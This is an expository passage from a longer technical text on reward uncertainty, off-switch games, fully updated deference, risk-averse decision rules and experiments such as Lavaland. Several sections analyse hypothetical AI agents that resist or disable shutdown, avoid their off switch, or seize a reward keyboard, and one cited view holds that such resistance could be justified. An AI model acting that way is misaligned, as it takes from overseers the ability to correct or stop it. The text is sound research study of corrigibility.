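The derivation assumed that the robot's policy cannot respond to new evidence about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that this assumption is common in artificial intelligence, and that an off switch violates it. A garden owner who is at home also violates it, because the robot can get new evidence from the owner and respond to it.

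Suppose the owner will answer truthfully and the time spent asking reduces the robot's reward by 0.5. If the answer is A, which has probability 1 − p, the robot crosses and gains 2. If it is B, the robot stays on the path and gains 0. The expected reward from asking is therefore 2(1 − p) − 0.5, or 1.5 − 2p.

| p | Cross at once | Stay on the path | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.4 | Cross |
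| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.3 | Ask |
| 0.3 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | Ask |
| 0.8 | −6.0 | 0 | −0.1 | Stay |

Asking is better than crossing when p is above 0.0625 and better than staying when p is below 0.75. At p = 0.1 the answer itself is worth 0.8, because it has a one in ten chance of saving the robot from a loss of 8. So the robot may stop and ask because of a doubt that a million deliveries did not change. Once it has the answer, p is 0 or 1, so it never asks about flowers again.

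The robot will ask at a lower p if it expects to face more gardens. If a hundred identical choices lie ahead and a single answer settles them all, asking raises expected reward for any p above 0.000625, about 1 in 1,600. This assumes that the robot learns nothing from crossing. The value of information can also favour careless ways of learning. If an owner who minds always complains, the robot can find out by trampling the first flower bed, and it will prefer this to asking whenever p is below 0.0625.

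The owner's answers may also be wrong, say one time in ten. At p = 0.1, an answer is then worth 0.54, barely more than the reward lost by asking. If the owner says crossing is fine, p falls to about 0.012. The robot is still in doubt and could ask the owner again, but a second answer would be worth nothing even if asking lost no reward. A contrary answer would cancel the first and return p to 0.1, where the robot crosses anyway.

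### The off switch as a source of information

In the earlier off-switch example, acting at once was worth 2 and waiting for the person was worth 3. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the switch stops the robot. Waiting is then worth half of 2, or 1, which is less than acting at once. The robot is as uncertain about the reward as before, but the switch no longer carries information about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this comparison to explain why their robot treats a person's decision differently from a lightning strike.

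Two kinds of doubt look alike in the robot's posterior. Past deliveries could not settle whether gardens matter, but the owner's decision at the gate can, because an owner who minds will say no and one who doesn't will say yes. The robot therefore expects more reward if it defers to the owner. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that other doubts cannot be settled by any amount of behaviour in any environment. Suppose the robot also thinks that people may refuse out of habit, so that an indifferent owner would say no just as reliably as one who cares. A refusal then has the same probability under A and B, so it does not change p. With p at 0.1, the robot will cross the garden while the owner is telling it not to.

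The information must also be something the person has and the robot lacks. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to cases where each side sees only part of the situation. In its example, a robot has code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for version 1.0 is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while code for version 2.0 is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0.

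If the robot always waits, the person does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of 1. The pair can get 1.75 if the robot runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. So in the best arrangement, the robot sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person. Garber and colleagues prove that a robot that observes everything the person observes never needs to defer. But they also find cases where giving the person more information, or the robot less, makes the robot defer less often.

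*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the robot learns the reward. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. Here the message is a set of the person's choices between options, which the robot uses to estimate each option's value. The robot then plays the off-switch game, in which it takes a new option, keeps the status quo or defers to a person whose judgement may contain random error.

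| | The robot is certain of the person's values | The robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The person never errs | Deferring is as good as anything else | Deferring is always optimal |
| The person sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if the doubt outweighs the errors |

A robot that is certain of a person's values never defers if sending messages carries any penalty, even when the person never errs. Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 cases, each with 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept only a single best estimate of the person's values never deferred, while robots that kept even an approximate posterior sometimes did. They conclude that designers should avoid learning methods that provide no measure of uncertainty.

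This supports representing doubt, but it doesn't show that the doubt will last. The relevant doubt is about the difference in value between the new option and the status quo. Thirty noisy choices leave much of it unresolved, but informative choices between those two options would steadily remove it. The choices would still not reveal how large the values are, which affects whether asking is worthwhile. Benavoli and colleagues therefore have to express the cost of a message relative to the value of the status quo.

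The way researchers collect the choices can also weaken deference. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who must choose between two options that they cannot compare. If offered the same pair again, the person may choose the other option. A robot that assumes one option in every pair is better will read this switch as a mistake, which gives it less reason to defer to the person. Letting people say that they cannot compare the options would avoid this.

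### Expected information gain

Michael Cohen, who studies the theory of Bayesian agents, argues that people who expect uncertainty to make an agent cautious are confusing uncertainty with expected information gain. An agent that expects to learn more about its reward has a reason to hold back until it has, whereas an equally uncertain agent that expects to learn nothing just optimises the average over the rewards it considers possible, weighted by their probability.

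Expected information gain is how far the agent's next observation would move its beliefs, averaged over everything it might observe. This distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When p is 0.1, a truthful answer about the garden has an expected gain of 0.47 bits, which is all of the agent's uncertainty. If nobody can answer, the uncertainty is still 0.47 bits, but the expected gain is zero.

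The expected information gain also runs out when there is plenty to learn. An agent that starts with 1,024 equally probable reward functions has 10 bits of uncertainty, and its expected gains cannot add up to more than that. It can therefore expect at most 100 occasions on which it stands to learn at least a tenth of a bit. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses this argument to prove that an agent's exploration eventually fades, provided its prior has finite entropy. The agent in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) explores by handing control to a human mentor, with a probability of at most a fixed multiple of the information it expects to gain. Its reliance on the mentor must therefore fade too. These proofs concern uncertainty about the environment, but the bound also applies to uncertainty about a reward.

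For an expected-reward maximiser, however, value of information is a better measure of caution than information gain. It can fall to zero while there is still something to learn. The second question to the unreliable owner had positive expected information gain but no value, because neither answer would have changed what the robot did.

Free information can do harm in some settings. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes, citing work by Brian Skyrms, that the usual guarantee against this fails when the agent's actions change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. The paper also treats inquiry as able to change a person's values as well as reveal them. An owner who has never thought about the flower bed may start to care about it because the robot asked. In that case, the owner had no settled preference for the earlier record to hide.

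Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, work out how the prospect of learning affects an agent that can take irreversible steps. In their version of the assistance game, the person reveals the whole reward function at some random time, and the agent can learn nothing about it before then. If the chance of this is q at each step, the agent should act as though each situation s had the reward

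(1 − q) × averaged reward of s + q × average, over the candidates, of the best value attainable from s,

with the discount reduced from β to (1 − q)β. The second part rewards the agent for staying in situations from which it could still do well under many different reward functions.

Suppose a robot can commit itself permanently to one of two jobs. One job is worth 2 a step and the other 0, and the robot has no idea which is which. With a discount of 0.9, committing now has an expected value of 10. Waiting earns nothing until the person says which job is better, and then 2 a step, worth 20 from that point. If the person speaks with probability q at each step, waiting is worth 20q ÷ (0.1 + 0.9q), which is more than 10 only if q is above 1/11. At q = 0.01 waiting is worth about 1.8, so the robot commits at once, even though it is just as uncertain about the jobs as it would be at a higher q.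 Turner and colleagues show that as the expected time until the correction goes to infinity, the agent can do no better than maximise the averaged reward.

They also warn that keeping one's options open is different from accepting correction. A robot could protect its ability to pursue future goals by making itself hard to switch off.

### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses these observations to argue against relying on doubt for safety. Suppose an AI has narrowed the possibilities to two equally likely reward functions, and the best compromise between them is worth 50 under either one. If the AI shuts down, people will pursue whichever is correct and achieve 60. The AI should then accept shutdown, even though it could achieve 100 if it knew which was correct.

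But the AI can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which reward function is correct, and then collect nearly 100 itself. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a similar limitation of their model, in which the off switch is the only source of information. If the robot has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, consult them and then decide.

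Arbital argues that preventing an AI from learning the correct reward function by observing people would undermine its reason to defer, even though the AI could then never finish updating. The AI was willing to shut down only because people would then do something well suited to whichever reward function was correct. This requires people to behave differently depending on which of two reward functions is correct, and an AI can learn from any such difference. If people would behave the same way in both cases, and their behaviour is acceptable under both reward functions, the AI can probably find something that scores even better under both. If its doubt has no connection with human behaviour at all, it has no incentive to defer, and it eventually optimises the averaged reward.

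The step about finding something better is only a plausible guess, but the rest follows from the averaged-reward result. The garden falls between Arbital's cases because the past record doesn't help the robot but the owner's next decision will. In the garden, the robot does defer to the owner once for each thing it needs to know.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange on this argument between Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell agreed that an AI with no way to learn more could maximise the mean of its distribution, but said that an AI would generally act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. Yudkowsky replied that the AI stops exploring once more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain.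 He worries that for any learning rule people now know how to write, the resulting mean will be far from what people value.

Russell also objected that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every better goal a probability of zero. That is correct, but residual ambiguity can cause a mistake even without certainty. The robot gives the truth, B, a probability of 0.1, and it still crosses every garden if nobody can answer.

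Ivan Vendrov defends reward uncertainty against the argument. In Vendrov's account, the AI resists shutdown because it believes that shutdown would be worse by people's own standards. If the true reward function is among its candidates and its beliefs are sound, it is right, and people should want it to continue. If it is wrong, the cause is a badly specified prior, or training that favoured effective action over accurate belief. Vendrov thinks critics should address those faults directly, because either would be dangerous under other approaches too.

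How well this defence works for unidentifiable rewards depends on whether the prior is calibrated. Suppose 1 in 10 owners mind about their flowers. A robot with p = 0.1 then gains an average of 1 per crossing, and although it ruins some flower beds, no policy available to it does better on average. If 4 in 10 owners mind, the same robot still expects to gain 1 per crossing but loses 2 on average. As Vendrov says, this is a fault in the prior. In ordinary learning, data would reveal the fault, but here no number of path deliveries will.

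Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, considers fully updated deference a good argument, but one that refutes only a narrow claim. Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction, because they doubt that anyone can write a learning procedure that gets human values right even with infinite data. They hoped corrigibility would let them avoid that problem. The argument shows that uncertainty about the reward does not let them avoid it, since the outcome still depends on what the procedure eventually learns. Christiano grants that uncertainty could be useful while the AI still has much to learn, and thinks an AI might learn to be corrigible as one of the narrower things that people want from it.

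### Certainty about the reward and certainty about the policy

Responding to Cohen's *IRL in General Environments*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah disputed the idea that researchers plan to run inverse reinforcement learning until it yields the one true utility function. Cohen later remarked that when the reward is unidentifiable, a Bayesian agent will not become certain of it even in the limit. Shah agreed, but asked why the agent would need certainty about the reward if it had certainty about the policy. Cohen called the point tangential, and the discussion ended there.

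Skalse and Abate's theorem on the ranking of policies implies that Shah's question is decisive in a fixed environment. The robot may be completely sure how to drive along paths even if it never resolves its doubt about gardens.

When there is a garden on the route, "certainty about the policy" could mean being sure which action has the highest expected reward or being sure which action the owner wants. At p = 0.1, if nobody can answer, the robot is sure that crossing has the highest expected reward. But it is not sure that the owner wants it to cross, and this ignorance lowers the reward by an average of 0.8 per garden. So Cohen's observation matters after a shift, but whether it makes the robot cautious depends on Cohen's other argument, about information gain. The robot hesitates if it can recover some of that 0.8 by asking, and otherwise drives on.

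Not every such loss matters. In a related discussion, Cohen suggested that an agent might need to identify the optimal policy by the time it stops learning. Shah thought this was too strong, because a household robot that never works out the ideal cleaning schedule is fine if it cleans fairly regularly. The garden penalty of 10 is a problem because it is large compared with the 2 that the robot saves.

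Shah does not find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling. An assistant with the right candidate rewards and an accurate model of human behaviour would end up optimising a fixed reward, and would not always let people switch it off. Shah accepts this, comparing the assistant to parents who ignore a toddler's furious wish that they were dead. The assistant would keep learning for as long as the expected benefit outweighed the delay. If it had a billion years to act, it would be worth spending a thousand of them to learn one bit that had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the result. Shah worries about the margin for error, because a slightly wrong model of human behaviour might lead to a badly wrong reward, and people could not then rely on the off switch.

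This defence works well for the garden, where the robot can resolve a high-stakes doubt with a short conversation, but it gives no protection against doubt that no behaviour can settle. If owners who care and owners who speak from habit are equally likely to refuse, conversation of any length has zero expected information gain about which kind of owner is speaking, so the assistant will not spend time on it.

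## Decision rules that keep an agent cautious

If p = 0.1 and there is nobody to ask, a delivery robot that maximises expected reward crosses the garden, just as it would if it had no doubt. A robot that evaluates its options separately under each candidate reward function can still take the possible loss of 8 into account, as long as it remains uncertain.

### Worst-case choice and conditional value at risk

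Under worst-case choice, the robot scores each option by its lowest value under any candidate reward function, then takes the option with the highest score. Crossing can be worth as little as −8, while staying on the path is worth 0 under both A and B, so the robot stays. It would stay for any p above zero.

Conditional value at risk is a milder rule. It scores an option by its mean value over the worst fraction f of cases, with each reward function weighted by its probability. If f is 0.2, B makes up half of those cases, because its probability is 0.1, and A makes up the other half. The option is worth −8 under B and +2 under A, so its mean is −3 and the robot stays on the path.

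| Rule, at p = 0.1 | Crossing | Staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | +1 | 0 | Cross |
| Mean of the worst 20 per cent | −3 | 0 | Stay |
| Worst case | −8 | 0 | Stay |

As long as p is no larger than f, the conditional value at risk of crossing is

2 − 10 × (p ÷ f).

The average was 2 − 10p, so in the garden this rule has the same effect as dividing p by f and then averaging. With f = 0.2, the robot treats a probability of 0.1 as if it were 0.5, and it crosses only if p is below 0.04. A more pessimistic prior would not have the same effect in general, because the rule adds weight to whichever reward function makes the option being considered look bad, which would be A for an option that was bad under A.

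Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply conditional value at risk to doubt about a person's reward. Their method maximises

λ × mean + (1 − λ) × conditional value at risk,

where the designer picks λ between 0 and 1. In the garden this comes to 4λ − 3, so the robot crosses if λ is above 0.75. They mix the two because they consider pure worst-case choice too timid. It could make a robot avoid every unfamiliar patch of red floor in case the patch is lava. They want the setting to suit the job: a car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, whereas a vacuum cleaner has much less to fear from a strange pattern on the carpet. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, also combine doubt about the reward with risk-averse planning. This is not the usual practice. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian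 Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), methods that compute a posterior over rewards often go on to optimise only the average reward or the single most probable one.

A million more deliveries along paths would leave p at 0.1, so every number in the table would stay the same. If each delivery had instead been 10 per cent more probable under A than under B, p would be about 1 in 124,000 after a hundred deliveries. The mean of the worst 20 per cent would then be almost 2, and the robot would cross. So under conditional value at risk, caution lasts only when behaviour can't settle the doubt. A robot using the worst-case rule would stay on the path even at 1 in 124,000, because its caution depends almost entirely on the rule and on which reward functions its designers let it consider.

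Under the milder rule, the robot's caution depends on both the ambiguity and the designer's choice of f. If p were zero, the robot would cross, and if the designer had chosen averaging, it would cross even at p = 0.1. The choice of f determines whether the robot is cautious at all, and the ambiguity explains why the caution lasts.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Michael Cohen's argument about information gain explains why an averaging agent stops hesitating once it expects to learn nothing more. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that remains reluctant to do unprecedented things even then. It has a list of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive. It can also call on a mentor, such as a human, to choose an action for it. At each step it does the following:

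1. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to more than β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers set.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward under any model it has kept. It picks the policy for which this figure, the pessimistic value, is highest.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world.
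4. It lets the mentor act if the result beats the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

This agent receives rewards as it goes, so it does not have to infer them from behaviour. It still faces the same kind of ambiguity, because two models can agree about every reward so far and disagree about an action that nobody has tried. If A and B were its only two models, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it would keep both and avoid the garden at a β of 0.95, but keep only A and cross the garden at a β of 0.85.

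Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the world-models, that the mentor's real policy is among the mentor-models, and that actual rewards never fall below some small positive number. They do not assume that situations repeat or that mistakes are reversible. Under these assumptions they prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the chance that it consults the mentor falls towards zero.

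Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time also approaches 1, though the mentor still might cause it. The designers do not have to describe E or even think of it. The theorem requires only that a program could detect E within the time and memory limits that define the agent's list of models.

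The proof uses a copy of the true world-model, altered so that every reward after E is zero. The two models make the same predictions until E happens, so Bayes' rule keeps the odds between them fixed, as it does for A and B. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the copy among its models, and the pessimistic value of causing E is zero. The agent therefore takes some other action, or hands over to the mentor if every policy has a pessimistic value of zero. The theorem depends on residual ambiguity because only E could rule out the copy.

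The two kinds of caution have different fates here. The agent asks its mentor less and less, but its avoidance of unprecedented events lasts.

Cohen and Hutter also give an informal example in which an agent has two models of its reward. In one, the reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and in the other, it is whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard. Both models fit the same history as long as the operators enter numbers that reflect their satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models expects little reward from seizing it, because that would displease the operators and so lower the reward under the first model. Cohen and Hutter do not regard this as settled, and think reassuring arguments should meet a higher standard of rigour than worrying ones.

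### Whether a safe setting is also useful

An agent pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer to its mentor, and people would then do better to employ the mentor instead. The theorem on consultation rules this out in the long run for any β below 1. But it gives no time limit, and Cohen and Hutter know of no finite-time performance bounds for agents in environments this general.

Their safety bound indicates how much pessimism a guarantee may require:

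chance that the agent is the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) ÷ (c × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the ratio of the altered copy's prior probability to w. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by letting the mentor act alone for a long time at the start. But this cannot raise c, because the mentor's ordinary actions are equally probable under both models. If w is close to 1 and c is one in a million, the designers must set β to 0.99999999 to guarantee a chance of at most 1 per cent. The agent then has to guard against nearly every model it has not refuted.

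Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent eventually matches the mentor despite its pessimism, and can sometimes do better. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½. For any β, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. They also argue informally that, in complex environments, an agent with β = 0.99 should be able to exploit any pattern that is at least 99 per cent likely to be real given what it has observed, and they think people miss such patterns very often.

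This argument is reasonable for an agent with β = 0.99 but much weaker at β = 0.99999999, since far fewer patterns are that certain. The agent may need less pessimism than the bound implies, but no theorem shows that a lower β is safe. Cohen and Hutter also say that nobody could run the agent as defined unless its list of models were very simple, so any practical version would be an approximation.

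### A common scale and a common zero

Rescaling B does not change which actions are best under B, but it does change the average, as the example of tripling B showed. At p = 0.5, crossing has an average value of −3. If every reward in B is a hundredth as large, crossing is worth −0.08 under B, the average rises to +0.96, and the robot crosses.

Scaling B down also changes the worst case for crossing, from −8 to −0.08. That is still below the 0 for staying on the path, so in the original garden a worst-case robot would stay on the path at either scale. If the path is shut, the robot can only cross or wait for it to reopen, and waiting loses 1 under both A and the original B. On the original scale, the worst case is −8 for crossing and −1 for waiting, so the robot waits. With B scaled down, the worst case for crossing is −0.08, but waiting still loses 1 under A, so the robot crosses.

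Behaviour does not supply a common scale, so someone has to choose one. If a robot assumes that people are equally sensitive to reward under A and B, it can infer the scale from the path record, because A and B agree about paths. However, the record cannot confirm that assumption.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) discusses this problem for an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. If one theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", simple averaging gives the second far too much influence. The theories may also not be comparable at all. Ecoffet and Lehman propose that each theory's influence should depend only on its probability. In one of their methods, the agent divides each theory's values by how much they typically vary between options.

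Ecoffet and Lehman measure the variation across all the situations the agent can encounter. If gardens are rare, A and B vary by almost the same amount overall, so the 2 and the −8 stay nearly in proportion. If the garden were the only choice the robot ever faced, the division would make the difference of 2 between the options under A equal to the difference of 8 under B. The robot would then cross whenever p was below 0.5, ignoring the high stakes under B that had made it cautious. Setting the scale this way assumes that ordinary choices matter equally under every candidate reward function, which is a plausible convention but still a designer's choice.

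Risk-averse rules also need a common zero point. Suppose we add 20 to the value of both options under B, so that staying is worth 20 and crossing 12. Staying is still better by 8 under B, and a robot that averages makes the same choice as before. But the lowest values now come from A, where staying is worth 0 and crossing 2, so a worst-case robot crosses. A robot that uses the mean of the worst 20 per cent also crosses at p = 0.1. As in the off-switch example, behaviour can leave such a constant undetermined.

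Brown and colleagues gave an agent one demonstration on a grid of white and red squares, with an unknown penalty for each colour. The demonstration avoided red squares but did not cover one corner of the grid, where the shortest way out crossed them. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and tried two risk-averse objectives.

One agent's objective was its total reward. Even with λ at 0, which puts all the weight on the worst 5 per cent of cases, it took a short cut through a red square, because white squares might also carry a high penalty and a long detour over them was risky too. The other agent's objective was how much better it did than the demonstrator, and with λ at 0 it avoided red completely. Both agents had the same posterior and the same aversion to risk, and differed only in the baseline from which the designers measured losses.

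### Refusing free information

A risk-averse robot may prefer to avoid advice, even when it is free. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent that maximises expected reward expect to do worse, provided that the agent is certain to update its beliefs correctly and some other conditions hold. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that this guarantee fails for several decision rules that give special weight to bad outcomes. Agents that follow these rules also give special weight to the risk that the evidence will mislead them, so they may prefer not to see it.

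The garden can illustrate this. Suppose the unreliable owner, who is wrong one time in ten, now answers for free. The robot uses the mean of the worst 20 per cent, and p is 0.1. If the owner says crossing is fine, the robot's valuation of crossing rises to about 1.4, and it crosses. The robot can foresee this. Before it asks, the plan looks like this:

| Result of asking and then acting on the answer | Probability | Value |
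|---|---|---|
| The owner minds but says crossing is fine | 0.01 | −8 |
| The owner says no | 0.18 | 0 |
| The owner does not mind and says so | 0.81 | +2 |

If the robot asks, the mean of its worst 20 per cent of outcomes is −0.3, while staying on the path without asking is worth 0. By its own rule, it therefore does better not to ask. A robot that averages over all outcomes would ask, since the answer is worth 0.54 to it. The risk-averse robot would also ask if the owner were wrong less often than about 1 time in 13.

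This refusal does little damage in the garden, where the robot just keeps to the path, but it is more serious when carrying on looks like the safe option. Suppose a robot that heats a greenhouse would save 2 in fuel by switching itself off if the plants are hardy, but lose 8 if they are tender, and it assigns a probability of 0.1 to their being tender. The numbers are the same as before, so under the risk-averse rule the robot keeps heating and prefers not to find out whether the owner wants it to stop, which gives it a reason to avoid its own off switch.

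Neth concludes that the robot in the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues loses its reason to defer if it has no reason to learn what people want. Even a robot that averages may refuse free information if it thinks it might update its beliefs incorrectly. Neth considers this doubt reasonable, partly because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general.

Valuing information is also different from deferring. In Neth's version of an example by Stuart Russell, an assistant believes that a hotel is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. If Alice's replies are wrong with probability ε, following them has an expected value of 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The assistant would still lose nothing by listening to her, because it could book the hotel whatever she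 said.

A referee suggested to Neth that designers could avoid building risk-averse agents. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but considers it a significant loss, since many people are risk-averse and may want their machines to be too.

### Leaving conflicting rewards uncombined

In their December 2025 paper on incomplete preferences, Benavoli and colleagues propose that a robot keep conflicting values separate rather than combine them. It has a list of utilities for each option and ranks one option above another only if the first dominates the second, meaning it is at least as good on every utility and better on at least one. If neither dominates, the robot has no preference between them, and Benavoli and colleagues say it "remains undecided" and takes no action.

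They designed this for a person with several competing values at once, whereas the delivery robot is unsure which of two reward functions is right. If the robot treated A and B as competing values, crossing would be worth (2, −8) and staying (0, 0), so neither would dominate. This result does not depend on p, nor does it require a common scale or zero point, since multiplying B by 0.01 or adding 20 to it leaves the order of the options under B unchanged.

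If the owner always answers truthfully and asking doesn't lower any utility, asking first is worth (2, 0). This dominates both other options, so the robot has a clear reason to ask. The result agrees with a theorem by Benavoli and colleagues, which extends their results on deference to cover lists of utilities and shows that nothing dominates deferring to a person who makes no mistakes. But if asking lowers each utility by 0.5, it is worth (1.5, −0.5) and no longer dominates either option.

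When ambiguity leaves a robot without a preference, the default its designers chose determines whether it is cautious. A robot halfway through a delivery must do something, even if that means standing still. If the default is to keep to the path, the robot is cautious. If the default allows any option that is best under at least one reward function, another rule the paper considers, the robot may cross, because crossing is best under A. A longer list of candidate reward functions makes dominance rarer, so the robot would rely on its default more often.

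For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues recommend a different rule, in which the robot first compares options by whether they comply with the person's instruction about shutting down, and considers the task only to break ties. No gain on the task can then outweigh an instruction to stop. This caution comes entirely from the designers, and a robot that was certain A was correct would still obey the switch.

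## Experiments with agents that represent their doubt

Averaging and risk-averse decision rules both need a set of candidate reward functions. Researchers have built agents that hold such a set, trained them in one environment and then placed them in another that contains something new. The most informative experiments give the same candidates to an averaging agent and a risk-averse one, because any difference in behaviour must then come from the decision rule.

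### Treating a designer's reward as evidence

Robot designers often write the reward function themselves. In "Inverse Reward Design" (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that a robot should treat even a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. Suppose Alice designs a reward for a robot bound for Hawaii, but tests it only on dirt and grass. Her reward is evidence about which behaviour is good on dirt and grass, but not on lava.

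Their model of Alice is

probability that she writes reward w ∝ exp(m × true value of the behaviour w produces in her test environment),

where m measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot reasons backwards from this to a posterior over the true reward. In one approximation, it works out how it would behave under Alice's reward in her environment, and then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if it had watched m demonstrations of that behaviour.

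Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares on a route. No route in Alice's environment crosses lava, so if the weights are independent in the robot's prior, its posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior. Raising m narrows the posterior for the other weights but doesn't change the one for lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. Alice's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test map was 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They counted how often the robot's route touched lava, in four versions of the problem:

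- The robot has a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava.
- The robot has two sensors that always agree on Alice's map. On lava, one sensor reads "target" and the other reads "grass".
- The robot has no lava indicator. Each square gives a reading of 50 numbers, and Alice's reward is a linear function fitted to 1,000 sample readings from familiar terrain.
- The robot gets the same kind of readings, but a classifier first sorts every square into dirt, grass or target, and Alice's reward applies to the result.

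In the second version, a reward that relies on either sensor fits Alice's choice equally well, so a robot that plans for the worst case heads for a target that both sensors recognise. In the first three versions, the robot with a posterior was much better at avoiding lava than one that took Alice's reward literally. The fourth version was harder for every method because the classifier could label a lava square as a target before the robot reasoned about rewards.

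The robot planned for the worst reward in a sample from its posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected the more obvious plan of maximising expected reward because it would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". However, their baseline robot had neither a posterior nor any aversion to risk, so the results don't separate the effects of the two.

The robot was substantially more reliable when it found the worst sampled reward afresh at each step than when it found one for the whole route. Over a whole route, a single sampled reward has to give low values to every kind of terrain at once, and a small sample may not contain such a reward. The researchers also compared three zero points for measuring losses. The best was the average set of features the robot would have met on Alice's map, probably because the test maps usually still allowed a similar route. They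 chose it after a preliminary comparison on versions of the same task, and they expected the best choice to vary with the situation.

A drawback of the method is that a robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell later extended the inference to a sequence of rewards that a designer writes over time. Studies with human participants found that this could reduce design effort and improve the robot's performance in new environments.

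### Asking about new environments in batches

A robot that can ask a person about its reward function should become less cautious as it gets answers. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tested a robot that asks such questions and is risk-averse in the meantime. The work builds on a method by Mindermann and colleagues (2019), in which the robot offers a person several reward functions and the person picks the one that produces the best behaviour in a given environment. Liampas groups the environments that the robot meets into batches, and the robot asks the same question separately for each environment in a batch.

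With a single environment, the robot came close to the best possible performance after about 50 questions, but it never fully identified the reward. With batches of ten environments, one question was enough, answered once for each environment. Batches of five needed three to six questions. These results fit the theorems on identifiability, which imply that a second environment can reveal information about the reward that more data from the first cannot.

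Liampas also gave the same posterior to two planners. One maximised expected reward, while the other subtracted a penalty for variance:

score of a step = mean reward over the sample − c × variance of the reward over the sample.

With c at 1, the risk-averse planner consistently chose routes whose reward was more certain. While the robot was still unsure, these routes earned much less true reward. The shortfall shrank abruptly at the point where the averaging planner became optimal. By then the robot was almost sure of the reward, so there was little variance left to penalise. Caution faded in this experiment because the questions could resolve all the doubt that mattered.

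In another run, each new batch introduced features that earlier batches lacked. The robot still learned to behave optimally after about 40 answers. While the robot was very uncertain, the rewards of the risk-averse planner's routes had about half the variance of those from the averaging planner.

The "person" in these experiments was a program that knew the true reward, and Liampas points out that a real person would find the questions much harder. The form of the question mattered even for the program. When it had to give one answer for a whole batch, the posterior never settled on a single reward. A heavy variance penalty is also risky because it makes the robot avoid uncertainty rather than harm, so the robot might prefer an action that it knows to be harmful to a probably good one whose reward is uncertain.

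### Learning when to ask for help

In Lavaland, the researchers chose the features and the zero point by hand. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent to discover for itself which actions are cautious. They define caution as aversion to the risk from uncertainty "remaining after repeated interactions with the environment", which is close to caution based on residual ambiguity.

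Their agent trains on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and has eleven actions. Ten name a digit, and give a reward of 1 if the digit is right and 0 if it is wrong. The eleventh always gives 0.25. The researchers call it asking for help, but the agent sees only a numbered action. After training, the researchers show it pictures of clothing or letters. Its training doesn't establish what reward it would get for naming a digit when the picture shows a boot.

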